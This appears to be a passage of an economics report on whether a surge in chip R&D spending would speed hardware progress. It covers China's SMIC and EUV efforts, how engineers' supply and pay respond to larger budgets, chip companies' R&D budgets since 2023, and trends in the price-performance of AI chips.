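China has spent more than Japan, over a longer period, but American export controls have kept it from buying the best chipmaking machines. Its main state fund, the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, or roughly $95 billion in total. Most of this money pays for shares in companies and for factories, so the total is not comparable with an R&D budget.

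Confirmed evidence of China's progress in chipmaking comes mainly from companies that take chips apart, such as TechInsights. SMIC, China's largest foundry, began producing 14 nm chips in volume in late 2019. TechInsights found 7 nm SMIC chips in bitcoin-mining machines that had been on sale since 2021, and in a Huawei phone in 2023. TSMC had started 7 nm production in 2018. SMIC made its 7 nm chips without EUV machines, by printing each layer in several passes with older ones. In late 2025 TechInsights found a more advanced SMIC chip in another Huawei phone. It placed the chip in the 5 nm class, but well short of the density of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm chips.

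SMIC reached 7 nm quickly and on a fairly small R&D budget. In 2017 it hired Liang Mong-song, who had led research at TSMC and Samsung. In a resignation letter that became public in December 2020 (he later stayed), Liang wrote that his team of more than 2,000 engineers had developed five generations, from 28 nm to 7 nm, in about three years, which normally took a company ten. He had reason to stress his own success, but the chips that TechInsights found broadly support the timing. SMIC's R&D budget was under $0.7 billion a year, about a quarter of TSMC's in 2018. However, the Financial Times reported in 2024 that SMIC charged 40–50% more than TSMC for its 5 nm and 7 nm processes and that its yields were less than a third of TSMC's. SMIC has not published figures that would confirm this. If the report is right, China closed much of the gap in transistor density without closing the gap in computing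 per dollar.

The evidence on EUV is weaker. In December 2025 a Reuters investigation, based on people with knowledge of the project, described a prototype EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. Its main claims were:

- A team that included former ASML engineers finished the prototype in early 2025. It fills almost an entire factory floor.
- The machine generates EUV light but has not produced working chips.
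- Huawei coordinates companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers in all. About 100 recent graduates take apart and rebuild parts of ASML machines, and some recruits received signing bonuses of several hundred thousand dollars.
- The government wants working chips from the machine by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

The Chinese government has not confirmed any of this, and no outside engineer has published a test of the machine. No reliable figure exists for the project's budget. Chinese patents on EUV light sources and the public careers of some of the researchers make a serious programme likely, but they don't show how well the prototype works.

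Even meeting the official goal would leave China some way from production. Engineers used one of ASML's 2006 prototypes to print a layer of a working test chip in 2008, but volume production took another 11 years. ASML spent much of that time making the light strong enough, and Reuters' sources reported no Chinese solution to that problem. A Chinese machine with weaker light could still be useful, since China can't buy ASML's machines and may accept much higher costs per chip, but it would not then lower the cost of computing.

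### Catching up and moving the frontier

Rapidus, SMIC and the Chinese EUV team had advantages that a company at the frontier lacks. They knew that the technology worked and roughly how, and they could license it, buy machines built for it, or hire people who had developed it. Chinese engineers, for example, could start out knowing that a laser fired at tin droplets was the right light source, which ASML had spent years finding out.

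| Programme | What it could copy, buy or hire | Start | Result | Time from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC, 7 nm | Standard machines, experienced engineers | 2017 | First chips 2021, phones 2023 | 4–6 years |
| Intel, 18A | EUV machines, its own earlier transistor research | 2021 | Volume production in late 2025 | Over 4 years |
| Rapidus, 2 nm | IBM's process, EUV machines | 2022 | Planned for 2027–28, and 2028–29 or later for AI chips | 5–7 years or more |
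| Chinese EUV machine | ASML's published work and older machines, former ASML staff | About 2019 | First working chips by 2028 (goal) or 2030 (reported estimate) | 9–11 years |

A surge at the frontier would therefore probably be no faster than the followers were. They had billions of dollars and already knew most of what would work, yet they still took four years or more to get from starting a process to volume production. TSMC's chairman says a new node at the frontier takes five to seven years, so the followers' advantage seems to save perhaps a year or two. Liang's account suggests a larger saving, since five generations in three years is about three times the normal pace. But SMIC was working on several generations at once, and the machines and materials for all of them already existed.

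These cases are an imperfect guide to how quickly a surge in spending would work. Rapidus had to hire a workforce and build a factory while learning the process. TSMC already has both, so an established company might respond to extra money faster than a new one. However, Intel, the best example here of an established company, still took more than four years. Export controls also slowed China in ways that would not affect a surge in Taiwan or the United States.

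These programmes spent most of their money on independence from foreign suppliers and very little on being first to develop new technology. Their results are therefore a poor measure of λ at the frontier, but a surge could repeat the pattern. If AI makes chips more valuable, governments will have more reason to want their own producers, and a large share of the extra spending could go to duplicating 2 nm processes that already exist elsewhere.

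Famous programmes are also an unrepresentative sample. People write histories of SEMATECH because the American industry recovered, and journalists follow Rapidus because of its large subsidy. Less successful attempts leave fewer records. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, gave up its 7 nm process in 2018 after years of work because it could not afford to continue. Hongxin, a start-up in Wuhan, China, planned to invest 128 billion yuan and hired a former head of research at TSMC to run it, but ran out of money in 2020 without making a chip. Counting such cases would lower the average return on crash spending.

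## Engineers, wages and training time

SMIC and the Chinese EUV project gained experienced people by hiring them from rivals, which the whole industry can't do at once. How much research a spending surge buys therefore depends on how many new engineers higher pay attracts and how long they take to train.

### How a larger budget turns into higher pay

R&D spending on staff equals the number of researchers times their average pay. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, points out that if the number of researchers can't change, any extra spending on staff only raises their pay.

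In practice the number does change somewhat, because higher pay attracts people from other work. Economists describe this with the elasticity of supply, ε (epsilon), which is the percentage rise in the number of researchers when their pay rises by 1%. The effect of a larger budget follows in three steps:

- The number of researchers N is proportional to w^ε, where w is pay. Turned round, w is proportional to N^(1/ε).
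- Spending E equals w × N, so it is proportional to N^(1 + 1/ε).
- N is therefore proportional to E^(ε/(1+ε)). A budget k times as large hires k^(ε/(1+ε)) times as many people, and pay rises by a factor of k^(1/(1+ε)).

If ε is 1, quadrupling spending doubles both the number of people hired and their pay. Progress then speeds up by a factor of 2^λ, where λ is the exponent for people, so a λ of 0.39 makes it 1.3 times as fast.

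| ε | Staff with twice the budget | Pay with twice the budget | Staff with ten times the budget | Pay with ten times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | 2.0 times | 1.0 times | 10 times |
| 0.14 | 1.09 times | 1.8 times | 1.3 times | 7.5 times |
| 0.54 | 1.27 times | 1.6 times | 2.2 times | 4.5 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 1.59 times | 1.3 times | 4.6 times | 2.2 times |

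The factor of 0.35 in *GATE* corresponds to an ε of 0.54, the third row. The paper's range for the factor, 0.25 to 1, runs from an ε of 0.33 to an unlimited supply of engineers.

The formula is pessimistic in one respect, because it treats staff as the only cost when they account for about two thirds of total costs. If laboratories could buy more equipment without its price rising, and results depended on staff and equipment in proportion to their shares of costs, four times the budget at an ε of 1 would buy about 2.5 times the research instead of twice. In the first years of a surge, though, research machines would probably be scarce too.

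It also assumes that companies pay existing engineers as much as new recruits. Signing bonuses let a company pay more only to new recruits, which saves money until its existing engineers ask for the same or leave.

### What higher research budgets did to pay

In the best-known test, *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) compared US federal R&D spending with scientists' and engineers' pay in the Current Population Survey, a regular government household survey. Federal R&D rose by 11% relative to GDP between 1980 and 1984, during a defence build-up. According to Romer's summary, Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%.

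According to *Rerouting the pork barrel*, a journalist's account of the research, electrical, mechanical and metallurgical engineers also gained, but civil and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not. This makes a general boom in engineers' pay a less likely explanation for the result. Chip companies hire many electrical engineers and materials specialists, so pay for these workers would probably rise in a surge of chip R&D spending too.

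If total spending on physicists and aeronautical engineers had also risen by 11%, the formula would give an ε of about 0.7 for physicists and 1.1 for the engineers. But the government paid for only part of their work, so total spending on them probably rose by less than 11%, and the true ε would be lower.

Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what R&D policy achieves may be 30–50% too high. That would mean about a quarter to a third of the apparent extra research was higher pay for the same work. He also argued that higher pay discourages research at companies that receive no government money. In a chip surge, makers of car chips and sensors would have to pay higher salaries without sharing the profits from AI.

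Later studies disagree about the size of the effect, partly because they measure different things:

- Lokshin and Mohnen (2013), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, followed Dutch firms from 1997 to 2004 while the rules of a tax credit for research staff changed. When the share of pay that the credit covered rose by 10%, R&D pay rose by about 2% in the short run and 2.4% in the long run. This measures how firms share a subsidy with their staff, so it doesn't give ε directly.
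- Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, compared industries across OECD countries, and firms within France, using changes in defence R&D to isolate the effect of government money. In a 2019 draft they reported that 10% more government-funded R&D brought 4.3% more privately funded R&D, and that R&D employment really grew.
- Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025), in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, linked American inventors' patents from 1970 to 2019 to the patents' stock-market value. A 1% rise in the average value of patents in a field attracted only 0.14% more inventors to it. The figure was 0.17 before 1996 and 0.07 afterward.

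Goolsbee's results and those of Moretti's team can both be right, because one industry in one country can recruit engineers from other industries or from abroad, while a national build-up has fewer places to recruit from. A chip surge would fall somewhere in between. Verification teams could recruit programmers from the whole software industry, but a company that needs EUV specialists would find nearly all of them at a few other companies.

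The 0.14 estimate may be too low for ε, since a patent's stock-market value is only a rough measure of what its inventor earns. If inventors receive only part of an increase in value, they respond more strongly to pay than 0.14 implies. The estimate does include movement between technical fields, which a sudden surge would require. At an ε of 0.14, if every company in the industry doubled its R&D budget, the number of researchers would rise by only 9%.

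Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also describe how, when researchers are scarce, an established company can hire more of them than it needs in order to make them too expensive for a potential rival. In their data, more R&D by established companies was associated with fewer new firms and slower productivity growth in the same industry, especially where researchers were scarcest. This evidence is a correlation, but the few companies at the leading edge of chips would have both the money and the motive to hire this way.

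### The doubling of the NIH budget

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American academic research in biomedicine, had something close to a spending surge when Congress raised its budget from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) examines the effects.

Spending rose by 76% after adjusting for consumer prices, and by 66% after adjusting for the prices of biomedical research, including salaries. Research prices therefore rose about 6% more than consumer prices, which offset only around a tenth of the real increase in spending. By this measure, the doubling is weaker evidence of a pay effect than Goolsbee's defence build-up. One reason for the small difference in prices is that laboratories could recruit abroad. Much of the increase in postdocs (researchers in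 temporary jobs after their doctorates) came from foreign-born scientists, about half of whom had trained outside the United States.

The money quickly brought in junior researchers, but the number of principal investigators, the senior scientists who run laboratories, hardly changed. Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear sign that the doubling raised scientific output. For example, the number of biomedical publications from American laboratories kept growing at a steady rate after 1999.

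*Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) used surveys of American doctorate holders from 1995, 2001 and 2003 to compare postdocs before and during the doubling. Postdocs stayed in their temporary jobs for longer, and the number of papers each one published did not change significantly overall, though permanent residents from abroad published more. The last survey dates from the final year of the increase, so it could have missed results that took longer to appear. Total output could also have risen with the number of postdocs.

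Blume-Kohout and Clack (2013), in *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, found that biomedical scientists' relative pay and employment both rose during the doubling. When relative pay rose by 1%, about 3.4% more students entered doctoral programmes in the same year. But a doctorate often takes six years or more, so the new scientists began looking for jobs too late, just as the money stopped growing. The results rest on only 12 years of data, although economists had already found this boom-and-bust pattern, which they call a cobweb, among engineers.

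Even a strong response from students changes the workforce slowly. In Blume-Kohout and Clack's data, each year's new PhDs equal about 3% of the people in biomedical jobs. If a 1% pay rise leads to 3.4% more new PhDs each year, the workforce grows by an extra 0.1% a year, starting six years after the rise. Ten years after the rise, training would have added only about 0.4% to the workforce, which gives an ε of 0.4 from training alone. Many biomedical jobs don't need a doctorate, though, so employers could fill them faster.

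Growth in the NIH budget fell to 3% in 2004 and to zero by 2007, after the system had trained people for a higher level of funding. The success rate of experienced researchers' grant applications dropped from 35% in 2003 to 24% in 2006. The budget lost 22% of its purchasing power between 2003 and 2015, according to *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return*. Over those years, the number of people applying for grants in a five-year period rose from about 60,000 to nearly 90,000, while the number receiving them stayed near 27,500.

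Freeman and Van Reenen argue that funders should raise research spending gradually, because the cost of adjusting grows faster than the size of the change. Opening five new laboratories at once, for example, disrupts research more than five times as much as opening one. In a surge, however, each chip company would want to raise spending quickly to be first. Even if chip salaries boomed, students who remember earlier busts might hesitate to begin a long degree.

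### Which engineers are scarce, and how long they take to train

A chip company can't replace a lithography specialist with a good programmer. The table gives rough training times, which add the usual length of a degree to the time an engineer needs to complete one or more projects.

| Skill | What the engineers do | Approximate training time | Who could switch to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process integration | Make hundreds of manufacturing steps work together | 6–9 years at university, then 4–5 years developing one node | Process engineers from older nodes |
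| Lithography | Print finer patterns and correct errors in them | 6–9 years at university, then several years on the machines | Physicists and optical engineers |
| Analogue design | Design circuits for continuous signals, such as the fast links between an AI chip and its memory | 5–6 years at university, then about 5 years and several tape-outs | Few people outside the field |
| Verification | Write tests and simulations that find design mistakes | 4–6 years at university, then 1–3 years | Programmers and logic designers |

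Training in process integration is the hardest to speed up, because engineers learn it mostly on the job and a development project lasts for years. An engineer who joins a node late learns how to raise its yield but never sees the early choices that caused its problems. Almost everyone with recent experience of the most advanced logic chips works for TSMC, Samsung or Intel, or used to. Experience of building EUV machines is even more concentrated, with nearly all of it at ASML and its suppliers. Within a few years, a surge could double the number of beginners, but it would barely change the number of engineers who have taken two nodes from the laboratory to the factory.

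Verification is easier to expand because many programmers already have part of the training and the work divides well between people. AI could also replace some of the missing engineers there. A surge would therefore run into shortages sooner in process research than in digital design.

The best evidence that engineers' training can respond quickly to higher pay comes from the oil industry. After decades of little hiring, American oil companies raised starting pay for petroleum engineers in the early 2000s. Freeman and Salzman report in *Engineering in a Global Economy* that the number of graduates began to rise within two to three years, and by 2012 was five times the 2005–06 level. Universities expanded their courses because students asked for them. But if new graduates normally replace the 3% of a workforce that leaves each year, five times as many would expand it by only 12% a year, and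 companies would still have to train them.

Freeman and Salzman also mention two sources of engineers that don't depend on new students. About a third of America's 70,000–75,000 engineering graduates each year take jobs outside engineering because they prefer that work, and 70–80% of scientists and engineers in American industry do work other than R&D. A chip company could move engineers from its factories into research within months, but that would leave fewer people to run production while demand for chips was high.

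### Shortage projections

The figure American politicians quote most often is a 2023 estimate that about 67,000 new American chip jobs could remain unfilled. It comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's lobby in Washington, and the consultancy Oxford Economics. They projected that American chip employment would grow by about 115,000 by 2030, from 345,000 to 460,000, and compared this growth with the number of people likely to qualify at current graduation rates.

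Most of the missing workers would not be researchers. About 26,400 would be technicians, and only about 17,400 would be engineers with a master's degree or doctorate. The association uses the estimate to argue for more spending on training and easier immigration, so it has a reason to choose high assumptions, though the estimate could still be right.

South Korea's chip industry association made a similar comparison in 2022 and expected the country to be short of about 54,000 chip workers by 2031. That year the consultancy Deloitte estimated that the industry would need more than a million additional skilled workers worldwide by 2030, up from about two million in 2021. Deloitte based this figure on expected sales growth. It is the number of additional people companies would want to hire, and the shortage would be smaller because many of those people will be available.

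These projections all hold pay roughly constant. If companies can't fill jobs at today's salaries, they raise them, which draws some people from other careers and makes some projects too expensive to pursue. A projected shortage therefore tends to lead to higher costs and slower projects. Employers' warnings also have a poor record. Freeman and Salzman recount that in the 1980s company leaders and the US National Science Foundation predicted severe shortages of scientists, and that the foundation's head later apologised. All three chip projections also predate most of the AI boom, so they don't reflect the demand for AI chip designers in a surge.

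### Signs from 2025 and 2026

Demand for chip engineers has been strong at some companies and weak at others. In July 2025 Intel said it would end the year with about 75,000 employees in its main business, roughly a quarter fewer than a year earlier. The cuts freed experienced people for other companies to hire, which is hard to reconcile with a general shortage. By contrast, in September 2025 SK Hynix, the Korean company that leads in high-bandwidth memory, agreed to pay employees 10% of its operating profit as bonuses and removed the previous limit on them. Part of its profits from AI was thus passed on to existing employees.

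Companies and governments have also tried to stop experts from moving. In March 2025 Taiwanese investigators said they were looking into 11 Chinese companies, including SMIC, on suspicion of illegally recruiting Taiwanese engineers. In November 2025 TSMC sued Wei-Jen Lo, a former senior vice president who had joined Intel after retiring, over the possible transfer of trade secrets. Intel denied receiving any. Restrictions like these slow the spread of know-how between companies, so they could lead to more duplicated research in a surge.

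Visa rules matter because foreign students have supplied much of the growth in American research staff. According to Romer, American universities awarded 12,500 doctorates in natural science and engineering in 1986 and about 19,000 in 1995. US citizens accounted for about 2,000 of the increase and foreigners for 4,500. Foreign students still earn more than half of American engineering doctorates. In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B visa petition for a worker outside the country, initially for one year. Companies can afford that fee for a star lithography specialist, but it discourages them from hiring beginners, who are most able to add to the workforce later.

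Taiwan's R&D spending rose 8.5% in 2025 to NT$1.13 trillion (about $35 billion), most of it private (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan's R&D investment reaches NT$1.13 trillion in 2025*). People with master's degrees do most of the country's technology research, and Chuang's academic sources consider its locally trained doctoral students weaker researchers. Because a master's degree usually takes about two years, Taiwan can add staff faster than a country that relies on doctorates, but it may depend more on foreign-trained scientists for early laboratory work. In South Korea, Samsung and SK Hynix pay for university departments that guarantee graduates a job, but many admitted students choose medicine instead.

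Chip companies also compete with software for talent. In a 2023 commentary in Fortune, the computer engineer Rakesh Kumar argued that science and engineering graduates saw better prospects in faster-growing fields, including AI. He gave no figures, and rising pay at AI chip companies may have changed graduates' views since then.

### The cost of hiring elsewhere

A company that can't find enough engineers near its main laboratory can open new sites where engineers are easier to hire. In 2014 the consultancy McKinsey reported that chip design teams became about 20% less productive when they went from one site to three. A company that also tripled its staff would get about 2.4 times as much work done. This loss is modest compared with the effect of a low ε, so opening sites could be worthwhile.

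The McKinsey figure is old, and it compares projects that companies chose to divide. Those projects may have been larger or harder, in which case working across sites accounts for less than the full 20%. More detailed academic studies of software reached different results. James Herbsleb and Audris Mockus found in 2003 that changes to a telecommunications company's software took about two and a half times as long when people at several sites worked on them, mainly because such changes involved more people. Christian Bird and colleagues found in 2009 that parts of Windows Vista written at several sites failed only slightly more often than parts written at one. The first study measured speed and the second reliability, so a team could lose time by working across sites without making more mistakes.

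Manufacturing research is harder to split between sites than software development because the engineers share a pilot line. A new site needs its own line or has to wait for results from another site's. Digital design and verification are easier to split between distant teams, so a surge in spending favours new chip designs over new process nodes.

### Avoiding a double count

A forecaster should apply the pay effect only once. If λ describes extra people, the exponent for extra dollars is λ × ε/(1+ε), ignoring equipment. The 0.14 in *GATE* is already an exponent for dollars. Using the supply formula to turn a tenfold budget into 2.2 times the staff, and then applying the 0.14, counts the pay effect twice and predicts progress only 1.1 times as fast as before, instead of 1.4 times.

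Published estimates of λ that divide spending by graduates' pay are harder to sort, because they include any rise in chip engineers' pay beyond the rise in graduates' pay. Over several decades of gradual growth, that extra rise was probably small, so a λ estimated from such a period is close to a λ for people and still needs the pay correction in a sudden surge. An estimate from a short boom may already include most of the correction.

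Judging from the evidence on pay and training, an ε of 0.1 to 0.5 seems reasonable for the first year or two of a surge, 0.5 to 1 after five years, and 1 to 2 after ten. A permanent doubling of budgets would then increase research staff by about 5–25% at first, 25–40% after five years, and 40–60% after ten. The formula is less reliable for a tenfold increase. At an ε of 1 it gives 3.2 times the staff, but universities couldn't train that many specialists in five years, so most would have to come from other industries and would need time to learn the work.

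## The rise in chip R&D spending since 2023 and what it has bought

Nvidia's R&D spending rose 2.5-fold between 2022 and 2025, but the combined spending of six large chip companies, including Nvidia, grew only about as fast as the industry's long-run trend. The price-performance of AI chips has improved by about 49% a year since 2023, close to the average pace since 2016. Most of the extra research is too recent to have gone into chips on the market.

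### Eight R&D budgets

The figures below come from the companies' accounts. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so the table lists its fiscal 2026 as 2025.

| Company (currency) | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 compared with 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia ($bn) | 5.3 | 7.3 | 8.7 | 12.9 | 18.5 | 2.5 times |
| AMD ($bn) | 2.8 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 8.1 | 1.6 times |
| Broadcom ($bn) | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 2.2 times |
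| TSMC (NT$bn) | 125 | 163 | 182 | 204 | About 250 | 1.5 times |
| Samsung, whole company (trillion won) | 22.6 | 24.9 | 28.3 | 35.0 | 37.7 | 1.5 times |
| SK Hynix (trillion won) | 4.0 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 5.0 | Over 6 | Over 1.2 times |
| Intel ($bn) | 15.2 | 17.5 | 16.0 | 16.6 | 13.8 | 0.8 times |
| ASML (€bn) | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 1.4 times |

The Broadcom and Samsung rows are poor measures of chip research. Most of Broadcom's jump in 2024 came from buying the software company VMware in November 2023. Samsung's total includes phones and televisions, and its spending on chips alone can move very differently. The total rose 7.8% in 2025, according to The Korea Herald (2026). TechInsights put Samsung's chip R&D at $9.5 billion in 2024, up 71% in a year, according to Particle.news' *Samsung's 71% R&D Surge Reshapes Chip Spending Rankings* (2025).

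The six companies other than Broadcom and Samsung spent about $43 billion in 2022 and about $58 billion in 2025, at each year's exchange rates, an increase of 11% a year. If graduates' pay now rises 4% a year, these budgets would also have grown 11% a year had chip research effort followed its long-run trend of 6.8% a year. So the six budgets together did not surge. Intel cut its spending by $3.8 billion, while Nvidia raised its spending by $11.2 billion.

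Totals for the whole industry are less reliable. Evertiq's *Semiconductor R&D spending to rise 9% after record in 2021* (2022) gives a 2021 total of $71.4 billion, as counted by IC Insights, a research firm whose annual report TechInsights now publishes. TechInsights counted nearly $99 billion of R&D by the 20 largest spenders in 2024, about 96% of the industry's spending, which implies a total of $103 billion and growth of 13% a year since 2021. But the available figures imply two different totals for 2023. The top 20's spending reportedly grew by 17% in 2024, which would put the industry's 2023 total near $88 billion, while a share for Intel that TechInsights had published earlier implies about $100 billion. Growth in 2024 was therefore somewhere between 3% and 17%. Even the higher figure is not far above the 13% rise of 2021, before the AI boom.

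These totals leave out some of the fastest-growing research. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design their own AI chips but don't publish what they spend on the design work. China's spending is large but spread across many companies. TrendForce's *China's A-Share Chip Firms Reportedly Pour ¥68B into R&D in Q1–Q3 2025* (2025) reports that 228 listed Chinese chip companies spent 68 billion yuan (about $9.5 billion) on R&D in nine months. The largest spender, the equipment maker Naura, accounted for less than 5% of that total. Many of these companies are trying to replace foreign products they can no longer buy.

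Nvidia is the clearest case of a surge, though its R&D spending was already growing fast. It rose by 31% a year between fiscal 2017 and fiscal 2023 and by 36% a year over the next three years. Growth then sped up sharply, and Nvidia spent $7.1 billion on R&D in the quarter to July 2026, 64% more than a year before (NVIDIA, 2026). It had spent $1.9 billion in the quarter to April 2023, when the AI boom was just beginning (NVIDIA, 2023). AMD's R&D spending has also sped up, and was 31% higher in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier (AMD, 2025).

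### Dollars, staff and pay

Hiring explains only part of the increase in Nvidia's R&D spending. According to its annual reports, the company had about 19,500 R&D employees in January 2023 and 27,100 in January 2025, a rise of 39%. R&D spending rose by 76% over the same two years, so spending per R&D employee rose by 27%, from about $376,000 to $477,000.

This matches an ε of about 1.4 in the supply formula, well above the 0.1 to 0.5 that fits the whole industry at first, because one company can hire from its rivals. Some of the extra spending per person also went to things other than pay, since larger AI chips cost more to tape out and Nvidia's engineers use a lot of computing for simulation. But accounts value employees' shares at the price on the day the company granted them. Nvidia's share price rose so much afterward that longer-serving engineers earned far more than the accounts show,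 which would make them expensive for a competitor to hire away.

### Sales grew much faster than research

Companies have put far more new money into buying AI chips than into research on better ones. The first row below is the sum of the quarterly purchases in Epoch AI's sales data.

| Spending | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases of AI chips (2025 dollars) | $39 billion | $196 billion | 5.0 times |
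| Nvidia's R&D | $8.7 billion | $18.5 billion | 2.1 times |
| R&D at six companies (the table above without Broadcom and Samsung) | About $44 billion | About $58 billion | 1.3 times |
| TSMC's capital spending | $30 billion | $41 billion | 1.3 times |
| Worldwide sales of chip-making equipment | $106 billion | $135 billion | 1.3 times |

Factory spending and research spending thus grew at about the same moderate pace up to 2025. Factory spending has since picked up. SEMI expects spending on equipment for 300 mm wafers to rise 18% in 2026 and 14% in 2027, to $151 billion, according to Evertiq's *Double-digit growth in global 300mm fab equipment spending for 2026 and 2027*. Evertiq's *Samsung unleashes $73 billion blitz in AI chips race* (2026) reports that Samsung plans to spend over $73 billion on chip capacity and research combined in 2026, 22% more than in 2025. Some factory spending also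 supports research. Samsung's 2025 capital budget, for example, included a new R&D complex at Giheung, south of Seoul.

Nvidia's R&D spending as a share of revenue fell from 27% in fiscal 2023 to 9% in fiscal 2026, because revenue grew eightfold. In fiscal 2026 the company returned $41.1 billion to shareholders, more than enough to have tripled its R&D budget (NVIDIA, 2026). Its managers may have expected little benefit from growing that budget faster, may not have found enough engineers, or may have felt too little pressure from competitors. The accounts don't show which. They do show that large AI profits don't automatically become large research budgets, although models of an AI-funded surge tend to assume they do.

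Nvidia also bought research that another company had finished. In December 2025 it licensed the technology of Groq, a start-up that makes chips for running AI models, and hired its founder. Nvidia paid $13 billion that year and another $2.9 billion by July 2026, according to its cash flow statements. By then, a chip based on Groq's designs was in full production. Seven months is quick for a new chip, but the deal moved a finished design and its engineers from one company to another, so it hardly changed the world's total research effort.

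### New chips every year, new nodes less often

Nvidia released a new AI chip about every two years until 2023, then switched to yearly releases. AMD and the cloud companies also release chips more often now. Google released its fourth TPU generation in 2021, the fifth in 2023, the sixth in 2024 and the seventh in 2025. The table lists releases whose process is public.

| Chip | First sales | Process | New node for that company's AI chips? | Age of the node at first sale |
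|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Late 2022 | 5 nm class | Yes | 2½ years |
| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell) | Late 2024 | Improved 5 nm class | No | 4½ years |
| Nvidia GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | Spring 2025 | Same as GB200 | No | 5 years |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | Second half of 2026 | 3 nm | Yes | Over 3½ years |
| AMD MI300X | Late 2023 | 5 nm | Yes | 3½ years |
| AMD MI325X | Late 2024 | 5 nm | No | 4½ years |
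| AMD MI350X | Mid-2025 | 3 nm | Yes | 2½ years |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2024 | 5 nm | Yes | About 4 years |
| Amazon Trainium3 | December 2025 | 3 nm | Yes | 3 years |

All of these chips used nodes at least two and a half years old. TSMC started volume production at 3 nm at the end of 2022, so even the newest process in the table came from research the industry paid for before the boom. The extra R&D since 2023 can only have contributed through design, memory, packaging and small refinements to existing processes.

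Nvidia still introduces new architectures about two years apart: Hopper (the H100) in late 2022, Blackwell in late 2024 and Rubin in the second half of 2026. The releases in between are revisions. The H200 is an H100 with more memory, and the GB300 improves on the GB200 without a new process node. Even so, on Epoch AI's figures the GB300 offers 1.3 times the computing per dollar of the GB200, and it went on sale about six months later. Yearly releases therefore seem to have brought some gains forward by about a year, but they haven't shortened the interval between new architectures.

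### Measured price-performance

Epoch AI publishes the best series since 2023, a quarterly estimate of how much computing buyers got, on average, per dollar spent on AI chips. For each of 24 chips, it multiplies peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so that a chip doesn't score higher just for using shorter numbers. It then divides the total for all chips sold by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars.

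Computing per dollar rose about 2.5-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. The fitted trend is 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a November 2026 update, still gives 49%.

Price-performance improved by 6% a year until mid-2024, while the H100 dominated sales, and then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. The series covers little more than one change of chip generation, so its 12 quarters are not independent observations and the interval probably understates the uncertainty.

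The 49% rate is well above the 27.5% that *GATE* starts from, but the two are measured differently, so the gap is not clear evidence that the surge had an effect. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 was at its launch in 2016, which is also 49% a year over nine years. This compares the best chips at two dates, while the series since 2023 covers the average purchase, but there is no sign that improvement has sped up.

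Nvidia's R&D rose 12.6-fold over the same nine years, or about 28% a year with continuous compounding, and about 24% after allowing for 4% annual growth in pay. Price-performance grew by about 40% a year on the same basis. Dividing price-performance growth by pay-adjusted R&D growth gives an R&D return of 1.7, far below the 5 or so that comes from industry-wide budgets. Nvidia's research can't explain all of the progress, since TSMC and the memory makers contributed a great deal. Still, if only research on AI chips is relevant, the relevant research has grown much faster than the industry total, and its return is lower than the usual estimate.

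Peak speed per dollar may also understate what buyers gained. NVIDIA cites tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which Blackwell Ultra ran AI agents at up to 35 times lower cost than the Hopper generation. By Epoch AI's measure, the Blackwell Ultra GB300 provides only 2.3 times the computing per dollar of the Hopper H100. The tests include the effects of software, memory and the links between chips, and the 35-fold gain is the most favourable case. The average gain on real work probably lies between the two figures, and a large part of it came from outside the processor.

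### Prices, margins and the memory shortage

Changes in price-performance partly reflect changes in price. The H100 offered 25% more computing per dollar in 2025 than in 2023 because its estimated price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 and inflation lowered the real price further. Higher profit margins reduce price-performance. Nvidia's gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) rose from 66.8% in fiscal 2022 to 75.5% in fiscal 2025, excluding stock-based pay and some one-off costs. At the higher margin, a chip that costs the same to make sells for 36% more. Some of the rise came from selling more data-centre chips, which have higher margins than gaming chips, so the price of a given chip may have risen by less.

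Average computing per dollar also depends on who sells the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google's sixth-generation TPU offers 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But Google pays only its manufacturing partners' costs and margins, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. If buyers switched to custom chips, the average could jump without any advance in technology. Export rules have also moved the average. Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, offered a third of the H100's computing per dollar and accounted for about a tenth of all spending in early 2025. The H20 had disappeared by the end of that year, which raised the average slightly.

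The largest distortion in 2026 is the price of memory. Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The uncertainty ranges for the two dates overlap only if every component's cost is at an extreme at once. Logic stayed at about 13–14%, and packaging fell from 19% to 15%. The four companies' spending on this memory rose from about $12 billion in 2024 to $32 billion in 2025, according to *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026).

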